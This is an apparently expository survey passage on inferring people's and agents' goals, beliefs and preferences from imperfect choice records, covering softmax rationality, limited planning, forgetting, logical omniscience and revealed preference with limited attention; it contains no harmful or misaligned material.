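Any of the last five rows would show that softmax choice doesn't describe Yusuf. Only the last row suggests that he was getting information from somebody. The other results would be the same if he occasionally stopped liking A's coffee for a whole day.

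Economists have studied this problem as one of private information. In *Random Choice and Private Information*, Lu (2016) considers an agent whose choices look random only because an analyst can't see what it has learned, and shows how the analyst can recover that information from the choices. Lu also uses the spread of an agent's choices to measure how well informed it is. A wider spread indicates better information, whereas β would suggest lower rationality. If Yusuf's colleagues never told him anything, he would choose A every morning and look perfectly rational, but he would get no coffee on 30% of mornings.

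The missed message can also mislead an observer about what is good for Yusuf. Suppose coffee from A is worth 1 to him and coffee from B is worth 0, but A sprays hot water when it is broken, which is worth −10. An assistant that learned from his choices would rank A above B, because he chose A more often. But if the assistant doesn't know whether A is working, using A is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3 on average, so it should always use B.

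Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a person's choices but is missing from the learner's data "hidden context". They prove that when there is hidden context, the usual softmax method ranks options by how often they win comparisons, averaged over all the alternatives, rather than by their average value to the person. Their method estimates a range of possible values for each option. A wide range can indicate hidden context but doesn't identify it. They tested the method on data in which some people had compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for avoiding harm. It detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each comparison used.

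### Why changing β is not enough

Researchers who learn from people's choices usually fix β in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting it too high can cause serious errors in inference. If someone makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With β = 5, for example, Yusuf's true utilities would give each visit to B a probability of only 0.7%. The observer would instead infer a utility difference of 0.17, when it is actually 1, and conclude that Yusuf hardly cares which machine he uses. A low β is safer because the observer draws weaker conclusions from each choice.

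*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β in cases where a cognitive bias is likely to distort a person's judgement. This makes sense for unreliable judgements, but it wouldn't help with Yusuf, even if the observer knew on which mornings something unusual had happened. Even the lowest sensible value, 0, implies that he picks A on half of those mornings, and he never does. Only a negative β would fit his choices, and that would mean he prefers worse coffee.

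An observer can infer an agent's goals more accurately by considering what kind of mistake the agent makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports experiments with simulated people who had biases such as short-sightedness. Inferences about their goals were much less accurate when the observer assumed softmax choice instead of the true bias. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias did much better than one who assumed softmax choice, even when wrong about the bias's strength.

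### Reading a goal from a failed plan

A common reason for mistakes is that nobody can plan everything in advance. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

1. The agent draws a random search budget η, the number of situations it will consider. Medium budgets are more likely than very small or very large ones.
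2. It searches forwards from where it is. It chooses which situation s to consider next with a probability proportional to e^(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost. A larger γ makes the search more erratic.
3. When it finds the goal or has used up its budget, it stops searching and follows the plan it has so far.
4. It searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

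In step 2, the agent uses softmax choice only to select what to think about. Once it has a plan, it follows the plan exactly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a maze game with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each work only once. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It should first collect two keys from the bottom of the maze, but it uses the key it already has on the first door because this brings it closer to the gem, and then it gets stuck.

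An observer can still tell that the agent wanted the blue gem. But Ramírez and Geffner's formula, which compares the costs of successful plans, would give this goal a probability of zero, because no plan that begins with this mistake can succeed. In the limited-planning model, the mistake is good evidence for the blue gem, because an agent that wanted that gem and hadn't searched far enough would make the same mistake.

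To infer the agent's goal, the algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every recorded step, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the step, and replaces poor hypotheses with copies of better ones. It sometimes also proposes a new goal or plan for a hypothesis, so that a goal it dropped early can return. It never has to work out complete plans for every possible goal.

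Eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-planning method's and at 0.51 with a softmax method's. In one path the agent turned back to fetch another key, and people stopped believing it wanted the yellow gem. The softmax method still favoured yellow, because softmax choice makes an agent quite likely to undo its own steps by accident.

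The accuracy tests are less favourable to the new method than they first appear. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three-quarters of a path.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning | Softmax | Softmax, given the paths in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
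| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The softmax method has to calculate in advance how good every situation is for every goal, and it couldn't finish in the larger tasks. When the researchers specified beforehand which situations would occur, it ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planning method did, although it gave that goal a lower probability in three of the four tasks. No observer could have this information while the agent was still moving, so these results mainly show that the limited-planning method is practical. In the maze game, the limited-planning method took less than a second per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for the ordinary softmax method.

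The inefficient paths in these tests came from the same planning model the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on paths from five people, and it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze game and 73% in the spelling task.

### Slips and confused goals

An agent can also carry out a good plan badly or aim at slightly the wrong goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both possibilities. At each step, the agent has a small chance of doing something other than what it planned and a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one. A confused agent may later return to its original goal.

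In one spelling game, an agent stacks lettered blocks to form one of five words. In one animation it builds "paer", then takes the stack apart and builds "pear". Before the agent corrected the spelling, both people and the new model inferred that the word was "pear". A softmax model rated words such as "reap", which the agent could reach from "paer" in fewer moves, as more likely.

Alanqary and colleagues compared people's judgements with the model's in 16 animations of the maze game and 16 of the spelling game. After exclusions, the maze experiment had 18 participants and the spelling experiment had 27. The correlations were 0.87 for the maze game and 0.86 for the spelling game, higher overall than for softmax choice or for versions of the model with one type of mistake removed. The simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of animation. In the maze game, for instance, the models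 in which all mistakes are slips matched people's judgements about slips more closely, but were much worse at matching their judgements about bad plans.

How long a mistake lasts helps distinguish a slip from a bad plan. Alanqary and colleagues compare someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for her keys with someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first. In their maze model, the best-fitting chance of a slip was 5% per step. At that rate, one slip is believable, but ten in a row would have a probability of less than one in ten trillion, while a single failure to think about the keys would explain all ten wrong steps.

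People seem to make this allowance without always being aware of it. The researchers asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two animations they saw. When it had, 81% noticed in the maze game and 70% in the spelling game. In the spelling game, participants correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

These models assume that the observer and the agent share a description of the world, which a researcher has to write. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write this description from text and pictures. The method can then infer the agent's goal, what it believes and how much it wants to avoid each action. Ying and colleagues tested it on versions of the maze game with different rules. If a key opens only doors of its own colour, an agent that picks up a red key probably wants something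 behind a red door, but if keys open only doors of a different colour, picking up the red key rules out that goal. The method matched people's judgements better than language models that answered directly. However, Ying and colleagues went back to softmax choice to model how the agent chooses actions.

### How far the agent thinks ahead

Some agents think further ahead than others, and the same agent may think further ahead when it matters. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation an agent does along with its goals.

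Two mazes, each containing an orange star and a blue star, illustrate the need to model limited planning. In the first, both stars are easy to find, and the agent goes to the orange one. In the second, the orange star is no further away, but finding the route to it takes more searching, and the agent goes to the blue one. Softmax choice can't explain the difference, because it depends only on how good each route is, not on how hard the route is to find. An agent that can look only a few moves ahead would behave this way.

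If R is the agent's reward function and b its computation budget, the probability of choosing action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) · P(a | s, R, b).

The observer looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that make all the recorded actions most likely. Jacob and colleagues avoid a separate calculation for every budget by using procedures that can stop at any time and still give an answer. A search that looks twenty moves ahead produces an answer for each shorter depth along the way, so one run covers all twenty budgets.

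The first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. These results reflect ideal conditions, because the observer was given the search procedure and the rough rule the agents used to judge distant exits.

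They then used records of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener may call a purple patch "blue" if one of the other patches is also purple. The data covered 948 games with nearly 47,000 rounds. When the researchers grouped players by skill, allowing for different budgets hardly improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant, with 84.0% correct compared with 83.9% for the softmax version. But the inferred budgets made sense, in that the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes took the listener into account.

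In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player considers. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The gain in accuracy was again small. The method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an earlier model that varied how much players relied on their first instinct and 42.1% for one that didn't search.

Chess suits this method unusually well because both players see the whole board, the record contains every move, and the observer knows that both players want to win. In a maze, an agent that ignores a good exit and takes a nearer one may have a small planning budget, or somebody may have told it that the good exit was locked. An observer could tell the two apart by watching the agent near other exits that are equally hard to find, since a small budget would make it miss those too.

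### Separate parameters for beliefs, knowledge and actions

An agent's mistakes can also come from how it learns about the world. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) describe a general framework for modelling such agents, along with an example they call inverse bounded rational control. It gives a separate parameter to each of three weaknesses:

| Parameter | What it controls | Weakness |
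| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexibility | how far the agent's actions can depart from its habits | suboptimal actions |
| Optimism | how far the agent's idea of how the world works can lean towards what it would like | imperfect knowledge |
| Adaptivity | how far new information can change the agent's beliefs | biased beliefs |

The observer first sets a standard of good behaviour, then looks for the parameter values that best explain how the agent departs from it.

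Suppose two doctors each see a patient who has a 50% chance of being ill. A test comes back positive for 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so one positive result raises the probability of illness to 70%. Both doctors diagnose the illness after a single positive result. The first worries so much about missing an illness that she diagnoses it whenever she thinks the probability is above 65%. The second requires 90%, but she treats one positive result as if it were three and so calculates a probability of 93%.

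An observer who assumes that both doctors update their beliefs correctly will attribute the first doctor's low threshold to both. The observer could tell the doctors apart by seeing how each handles a patient who starts with a 68% chance of being ill, because the first would make the diagnosis at once and the second would order a test.

An observer whose model includes a parameter for overreaction may still wrongly judge the second doctor to be biased. The patient's daughter may have mentioned a symptom that is 5.4 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A doctor who reasoned perfectly from the test and the symptom would put the probability of illness at 93%. If the medical record contains only the test, the observer will mistake the effect of the daughter's remark for overreaction to the test. Jarrett and colleagues applied their method to records of dementia diagnoses, where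 relatives' remarks could easily matter.

### Agents that forget

Booth and Nittka's agents keep every message they receive. *More Than Irrational*, by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, models an agent that acts sensibly on what it remembers but may remember wrongly. Their example is someone who looks for a misplaced phone in several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it.

The simulated agent has to look at an object in one room, then walk to whichever of two places shows the same object. It gets a larger reward for arriving sooner. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The agent recomputes its beliefs from its remaining memories, so losing an old memory can change its current beliefs.

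Zhu and colleagues trained agents to do as well as they could with different values of θ:

- **θ = 0:** the agent looks once and goes straight to the right place.
- **θ = 0.4:** it keeps looking for a while before it leaves.
- **θ = 0.7:** it sets off, forgets, and goes back to look again.
- **θ = 1:** it doesn't bother to look and guesses.

A forgetful agent has good reason to look at an object several times. If the chance of losing a memory at each step is θ = 0.4, one memory has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, but the chance that at least one of three equally old memories lasts that long is 52%. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the agent was careless or enjoyed looking at the object.

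To infer θ, the observer considers many possible values, and for each of them many versions of what the agent might now remember. After each recorded action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates every version of the agent's memory, deleting items at random with the given θ.
2. It works out what the agent would believe with that memory.
3. It calculates how likely the recorded action is, given those beliefs.
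4. It gives more weight to the versions, and the values of θ, that made the action likely.

The observer only has to watch the agent, without asking it anything. Zhu and colleagues tested eleven values of θ between 0 and 1, with five runs of 100 steps for each. The average error in θ had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was below 0.01 by the end. Similar values can be hard to tell apart at first. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the algorithm took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6.

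Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left agents with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. All the agents were simulated, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. The observer also knew how the environment worked and had a full record of what the agent had seen.

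Forgetting could explain Ben's record without the text message. Suppose he started with two assumptions, an older one that a Friday dinner would not be at Carla's and a newer one that it would. When he first heard that the dinner was on Friday, he relied on the newer assumption. If he then forgot it, he would fall back on the older one the next time he heard the same news. To tell whether Ben forgot something or received a message, an observer must be sure either that nobody contacted him or that his memory is reliable.

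### What the models assume about the record

Two of the five explanations for Ben's visit to Carla's doorbell involve Ben's own limits, and the other three involve gaps in the record. The table shows which of these limits and gaps each model can represent.

| Model | Limits of the agent | Gaps in the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax choice | any, as random error | none separately |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | limited planning | misread situations |
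| Alanqary and colleagues | limited planning, slips, confused goals | misread situations |
| Ying and colleagues | partial view | none |
| Jacob and colleagues | limited computation | none |
| Jarrett and colleagues | partial view, biased beliefs, imperfect knowledge, rigid habits | none |
| Zhu and colleagues | partial view, forgetting | none |

The entries for misread situations refer to a small chance that the observer records a detail of the scene wrongly, such as whether a door is open. None of the models accounts for messages that the observer missed, such as an unrecorded phone call, or couldn't understand.

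An observer can also consider that the agent received a message the observer missed, but needs some idea of how common such messages are. Suppose Hanna walks to the bus stop, turns round and goes home. She forgets her keys on 4% of mornings, and on 1% she gets a call at the bus stop telling her that she needn't come in. A model in which forgotten keys are the only explanation gives a 100% probability that she forgot them. Adding the call as a possible explanation lowers that probability to 80%.

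Her next action is also informative. Suppose she would leave again within five minutes 90% of the time if she had forgotten her keys, but only 20% of the time after a call. The probability that she forgot her keys then rises to 95% if she leaves again in that time and falls to 33% if she stays at home.

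## Agents that miss the consequences of what they believe

An agent with a good memory and plenty of time can still fail to see what follows from its beliefs. None of the belief-revision rules discussed so far allows for this. If one of Booth and Nittka's agents believes p and p → q, it automatically believes q as well. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. No person is logically omniscient. Lipman (1999) points out in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* that someone can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference without knowing all the theorems.

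### How the assumption misleads an observer

Let p again stand for "the dinner is on Friday" and q for "the dinner is at Carla's". Greta expects the dinner to be at a restaurant. She hears that it is on Friday, and then that if it is on Friday, it is at Carla's. She believes both, but doesn't infer that the dinner is at Carla's, and still thinks it is not.

What the observer makes of this depends on how much Greta says after the second message:

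| What Greta says | Weakest core belief | The observer's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It's not at Carla's. | A Friday dinner can't be at Carla's. | She no longer believes it's on Friday. |
| It's on Friday and not at Carla's. | The dinner is on Friday and not at Carla's. | She rejected the second message. |
| It's on Friday, if it's on Friday it's at Carla's, and it's not at Carla's. | none | There is no explanation. |

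In the first row, accepting both messages would commit Greta to p ∧ q, so she would need the impossible conditional belief p ∧ q ⇒ ¬q. Booth and Nittka's algorithm therefore gives her the same core as Leo, p → ¬q. With this core, the second message rules out Friday, and she needs only the ordinary assumption ¬p → ¬q.

In the second row she also says that the dinner is on Friday, so the next round requires ¬p ⇒ p ∧ ¬q. This is also impossible, so the round adds p to the core. In the third row her stated beliefs contradict one another, so no core works.

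The more Greta reveals, therefore, the further the observer gets from the truth. In the first two rows, the observer is also certain that she would reject the news that the dinner is on Friday at Carla's, though she would probably say "Oh, of course." Assuming a missed message could remove the false core in the first row, since somebody may have told her in between that the dinner wasn't at Carla's, but it could not remove the false core in the other two.

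Defenders of the assumption know it isn't true of people. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, quote Gärdenfors, one of the founders of the classical theory, who calls it an idealisation and describes a rational state of belief as "in equilibrium under all forces of internal criticism". Pollock and Gillies agree that a tidy theory has to treat the agent's reasoning as finished. But they point out that actual reasoning is never finished, so even justified beliefs can leave out some of their consequences or contradict one another.

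The idealisation seems reasonable for working out what Greta ought to believe, but it causes trouble for an observer because the record contains what she said before she had finished thinking.

### Being unaware of a possibility

Logicians usually describe an agent's beliefs with possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. The agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. If p and p → q are true in all those worlds, so is q, which is why agents in this model are logically omniscient.

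In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Fagin and Halpern proposed adding a list of the statements the agent is aware of. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, but explicitly believes only those of these statements that are on the list. Greta could then explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q, because q hasn't occurred to her.

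*Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) gives the example of a firm whose shares are worth $100. A lawsuit might reduce their value by $20, and an innovation might raise it by $20. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but has never thought of a lawsuit. If she thinks the innovation has a 50% chance of happening, she should be willing to pay up to $110. An observer who assumes she has considered everything will conclude that she is sure there will be no lawsuit.

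The observer could test this by remarking that either there will be a lawsuit or there won't. This is a tautology, so it shouldn't affect a logically omniscient buyer, but it may make an unaware one lower her offer. The test isn't perfect, because a buyer who had already considered a lawsuit might take the remark as a hint.

Economists usually assume that an agent is aware of a statement if and only if it is aware of every basic statement in it. Under this assumption, Greta couldn't miss q, because anyone who believes p → q is aware of q, and so explicitly believes q if she also believes p. To explain how she misses it, we have to let the list of statements she is aware of be arbitrary. Such a list can even include "p and q" but not "q and p", which Schipper suggests might be useful for modelling people who read only the first few results of an online search.

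An arbitrary list can explain why Greta has no opinion about Carla's, but not why she denies that the dinner is there. Her explicit beliefs must all be true in every world she considers possible, and p, p → q and ¬q cannot all be true in a consistent world. Fagin and Halpern also model such cases by treating the agent as a "society of minds", each with its own beliefs. One of Greta's minds might believe the message about Fridays while another still expects a restaurant.

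### Worlds where logic fails

A more radical solution is to let the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic need not hold. In one such world, the dinner is on Friday, Friday dinners are at Carla's, and the dinner is not at Carla's. If this is the only world Greta considers possible, she believes all three claims.

The table compares these approaches. All of them start from Greta believing p and p → q.

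| What the model allows | She has no opinion on q | She believes ¬q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only possible worlds | no | no |
| Awareness built from basic statements | no | no |
| Awareness of any list of statements | yes | no |
| Impossible worlds and at least one possible world | yes | no |
| Impossible worlds only | yes | yes |
| A society of minds | yes | yes |

The awareness rows assume that she considers at least one world possible.

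Halpern and Pucella describe a drawback of the freest version in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. For any finite list of statements, there is a model in which the agent knows exactly those statements. The proof constructs an impossible world in which only the statements on the list are true. This works for Greta's three beliefs, but it works equally well for somebody who believes "the dinner is on Friday and at Carla's" and doesn't believe "the dinner is on Friday".

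So no general rule about knowledge holds, and an observer can't infer any belief that the agent hasn't stated. The observer can no longer safely conclude that Nadia already thought the dinner was not at Carla's, although that conclusion held under several revision rules. Bjerring observes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that if anything can be true in an impossible world, it is easy to model agents that can't make even the simplest deductions. It is much harder to model somebody like Greta, who misses some consequences but sees most of them.

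### Finding missed implications in choices

A person's choices can provide evidence about which logical connections they see. In Lipman's example, an agent chooses between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, a logically omniscient agent would know this and take the box, but most of us wouldn't know what was in it.

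An observer could ask how much money the agent would accept instead of the box. Someone who thinks all ten digits are equally likely believes the box has a 90% chance of containing $200, so it is worth $180 to them on average. Anyone who prefers more money to less and would accept under $200 isn't sure about the digit or doesn't trust whoever filled the box.

Lipman's general method constructs the impossible worlds from such choices:

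1. The observer finds out what the agent would choose after receiving each possible set of information.
2. If two sets are logically equivalent and lead to the same choices, the observer assumes that the agent recognises the equivalence.
3. If they are equivalent but lead to different choices, the observer adds an impossible world in which one is true and the other is not.
4. The observer then treats the agent as choosing what is best on average across all these worlds.

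For example, telling the agent that the digit isn't 1 adds no logical information, because this already follows from the definition of √2. If the agent then takes the box it had refused, the observer needs a world in which the digit is 1 to explain the change. Lipman argues that such worlds are no more arbitrary than utilities or probabilities, which economists also infer from choices.

The method doesn't fit every kind of limited reasoner. Suppose a woman can work out from a timetable when her train arrives, and from the arrival time whether she will be late for dinner, but doesn't have time to do both calculations. Lipman's conditions exclude her because they require that an agent who can do each calculation separately can also do one after the other. The same choices can also fit more than one set of impossible worlds. And Lipman concedes that an observer may never see enough of an agent's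 choices under different information to test the model conclusively.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, use bets instead. By their definition, an agent perceives that φ implies ψ if a bet that already pays when ψ is true never becomes more attractive to the agent when it also pays if φ is true. To test Greta, we could offer her a bet that pays if the dinner is at Carla's, then offer to make it also pay if both messages she heard are true. If she would pay even a little for this extra condition, she hasn't seen that the two messages together imply that the dinner is at Carla's.

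The main example comes from an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first statement implies the second. Some may have understood "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", and others "and" as "or".

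Bets can separate these readings. Suppose a bet pays if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and we offer to make it also pay if she is a bank teller. People who read "bank teller" as excluding feminists should prefer the new bet. People who read "and" as "or" should see no improvement, because their reading of the original bet already covers every bank teller. But the bets only show which implications people perceive, so they can't distinguish someone who reasons badly from someone who understands the words differently.

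Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that a person's preferences over all such bets uniquely determine how that person connects the statements. However, the number of bets grows quickly with the number of statements. Three statements can be combined into seven sets of winning conditions, and ten into 1,023.

They also describe what happens when someone realises that one statement implies another. The person's bets change, although they have received no new information and ruled out no possibility. In a record of the person's beliefs, this would look like the effect of a message the observer had missed. Ben drew opposite conclusions from the same news an hour apart. He might have known all along that Carla was away on Fridays, but made the connection only after giving his first answer.

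### Contracts that are hard to put together

Unlike the methods based on choices and bets, *A Model of Complex Contracts* (Jakobsen, 2018) specifies how an agent reasons. The agent reads a contract's clauses and can combine at most K of them at a time with what it already knows. After each step, it remembers only which outcomes are still possible for each option and forgets any connections between options. It repeats this until it can make no more progress.

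Jakobsen compares this to Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, the player can fill in one square at a time by combining a few rules. In a hard one, the player eventually needs to combine many rules at once and gets stuck despite understanding each of them.

Suppose Tomas can choose between two bonus plans, or take $50 instead. Each plan pays either $100 or nothing. His contract has two clauses:

- The two plans pay the same amount.
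- At least one of them pays $100.

Together, these clauses mean that both plans pay $100. But Tomas can't work out what either plan pays from one clause alone, so with K = 1 he learns nothing he can remember. Jakobsen assumes that such an agent judges each option by its worst possible outcome. Tomas therefore fears that both plans might pay nothing, and takes the $50. An observer who assumes Tomas understood the contract would have to conclude that he prefers $50 to $100.

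The observer can check this by offering Tomas a contract with the single clause "both plans pay $100". If he now chooses a plan, the description changed his choice. The observer still can't infer K from his earlier choice alone, because someone with the same limit but less caution might have taken the risk. The observer would also need to know how Tomas chooses when the outcome really is uncertain.

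A badly chosen contract reveals very little about K, the number of clauses an agent can combine at a time. Jakobsen shows that a designer who wants to exploit limited reasoning can do no better than a contract in which each clause rules out just one of the remaining possibilities. In one of his examples, such a contract has 23 clauses and 24 possibilities. Anyone who can combine six clauses at a time can work out the whole contract, while people who can combine only one end up with the same beliefs as people who can combine five. From their choices, an observer could learn only whether they can combine at least six.

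Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, find that workers facing real incentives can fail to take into account some features of a complex contract. In their setting, this made people work harder than fully rational workers would have. An observer who overlooked this might think the workers minded the effort less than they did.

### How much deduction to assume

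According to *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), solving the problem of logical omniscience requires the right balance between idealisation and the agent's logical abilities. For an observer, this means balancing explaining more records against learning more from each one.

Greta either believes or doesn't believe each of p, p → q and q, which gives eight combinations. Lipman considers agents that see whatever follows from a single statement but may miss what follows from two together, and the table includes these agents as an intermediate case.

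| What Greta is sure to notice | Combinations allowed | What the observer can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every consequence of her beliefs | 5 of 8 | q from p and p → q together; p → q from q |
| Every consequence of a single belief | 6 of 8 | p → q from q |
| Nothing | 8 of 8 | nothing |

The intermediate assumption allows for Greta's mistake, but it predicts that she would have realised where the dinner was if somebody had told her in one sentence that it was on Friday and that Friday dinners are at Carla's. If she is told this and still doesn't realise, an observer has to assume even less about her reasoning.

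The observer can't tell from the record of one dinner which assumption is right, but Greta's answers to similar questions can help. If she has combined two such statements correctly nineteen times out of twenty, a simple oversight is possible but unlikely, and the observer should also consider that she may have heard something else about the dinner.

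## Testing rationality with incomplete records of choices

Economists often know only what an agent chose and what else it could have had. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from such records. If an agent takes one option when another is available, it presumably prefers the one it took. Economists call this revealed preference, and an observer can use it to test an agent's rationality by checking whether one stable ranking of the options would explain every choice.

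### Choices that fit one ranking

Priya's canteen serves apple pie, brownies and doughnuts, though not always all three. Each day she takes one dessert from the menu, meaning the desserts on offer that day. A ranking of the desserts fits her choices if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle. Her choices would form a cycle if she took pie over a brownie, a brownie over a doughnut, and a doughnut over pie.

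Shopping is harder to test because a shopper can choose among infinitely many baskets. Suppose bread costs £1 and cheese £2, and Priya spends £5 on one loaf and two cheeses. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £5 on two loaves and one cheese. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £4, so each choice suggests that she prefers that week's basket, and the two choices contradict each other. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, the shopper could have been maximising the same utility function each time, one that increases in every good.

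The same function also gives a best basket for any prices that aren't in the record. So if a partial record passes the test, at least one fully rational agent could have produced it, but the agent who actually produced it may not be rational.

### Missing menus and missing constraints

Suppose Priya chooses pie from a menu of pie, doughnuts and brownies, and again from a menu of only pie and doughnuts. Any ranking with pie at the top fits both choices. But when the menu has only pie and brownies, she chooses a brownie, and no ranking fits both that choice and her first one. An observer who has a record of only the first two choices won't discover this inconsistency.

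Recording her choice between brownies and doughnuts couldn't expose a violation, because a ranking with pie at the top can have the other two in either order. Boccardi (2018), in *Predictive Ability*, uses this pattern to show that only some additional menus can expose a violation. If her next choice were random, a menu of pie and brownies would expose a violation half the time. Softmax choice is even harder to refute, because it gives every choice some probability.

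An unrecorded constraint can cause the opposite error, making consistent choices look inconsistent. Suppose Priya likes pie best and chooses it when all three desserts are available. The next day the pie has sold out, so she takes a doughnut. If the observer sees only the printed menu, which lists both pie and doughnuts, her two choices seem to conflict.

The observer could explain away any inconsistency by assuming each time that everything Priya didn't take had sold out. This kind of explanation is useful only if there are limits on what the observer can assume.

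### Options the agent did not notice

Perhaps the pie was there and Priya didn't notice it. In Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay's *Revealed Attention* (2012), the agent has a stable ranking and chooses the highest-ranked option it notices. Γ(S) is the part of the menu S that the agent notices.

Without further restrictions this explains everything. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, point out that any choices then fit any ranking, because the agent may have noticed only what it took. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add one condition. If the agent doesn't notice x, removing x from the menu doesn't change what it notices:

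Γ(S) = Γ(S \ {x}) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

Someone who looks only at the first page of search results meets this condition, because deleting a result from the second page doesn't change the first page.

Now suppose the observer has Priya's choices from every menu:

| Menu | Priya takes |
| --- | --- |
| pie, brownie, doughnut | pie |
| pie, brownie | pie |
| brownie, doughnut | brownie |
| pie, doughnut | doughnut |

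A canteen customer's choices from pairs of desserts form a cycle, so she isn't maximising a ranking of everything on the menu. She takes pie when pie, brownies and doughnuts are all available, but switches to a doughnut when the canteen stops serving brownies. If she hadn't noticed the brownies, removing them wouldn't have changed which desserts she noticed, and she would have taken pie again. So she noticed the brownies when she took pie, which means she prefers pie to brownies.

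We can't tell where doughnuts belong in her ranking. She may like them least and overlook the pie when it is next to them, or like them best and overlook them whenever there are brownies. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) lists 11 combinations of ranking and attention that fit this pattern. All 11 rank pie above brownies, so if the attention condition holds, it is a safe conclusion in Nittka and Booth's sense that she prefers pie to brownies.

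Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that with a complete record, such reversals reveal everything about the ranking that can be inferred safely. If removing y changes the agent's choice from x to something else, x ranks above y, and these comparisons can be chained together. The theory fits the record if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle. If we know that the agent prefers x to y but it chooses y from a menu that includes x, we can also infer that it didn't notice x.

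An agent can even prefer one option to another but never choose it when both are available. Suppose a shopper likes chocolate best, then crisps, then nuts, then popcorn, but visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. That aisle holds two products. Nuts and popcorn go there whenever they are in stock, crisps can't share the aisle with popcorn because the boxes are too big, and chocolate goes there only if space is left. The shopper therefore never buys crisps when popcorn is in stock, so an observer might wrongly conclude that she prefers popcorn to crisps.

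The reversals give the right answer. With all four products in stock, she buys nuts. When popcorn runs out, she switches to crisps, so she prefers nuts to popcorn. When nuts run out too, she switches to chocolate, so she prefers crisps to nuts, and therefore to popcorn.

If an agent's choices fit one ranking, there are no reversals and the method reveals nothing about the agent's preferences, because the agent may have noticed only the option it chose each time. Assuming that the agent always notices at least two options would be enough to recover the whole ranking from its choices between pairs.

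The conclusions also depend on why the agent misses options. Another theory, choice overload, holds that an agent who notices an option on a long menu also notices it on any shorter menu that includes it. Priya noticed the pie among three desserts, so on this theory she also noticed it next to the doughnut. Her choice of the doughnut now shows that she prefers it to pie, and the same record no longer shows that she prefers pie to brownies.

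Neither theory is reliable when the observer doesn't know what had sold out. Suppose Priya likes brownies best, then pie, then doughnuts. One day the printed menu lists all three, but the brownies have sold out, so she takes pie. Another day the menu lists pie and doughnuts, but the pie has sold out, so she takes a doughnut. An observer who applies the attention condition to the printed menus will conclude that she noticed the brownies and prefers pie to them, when she actually prefers brownies.

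### When a partial record passes the wrong test

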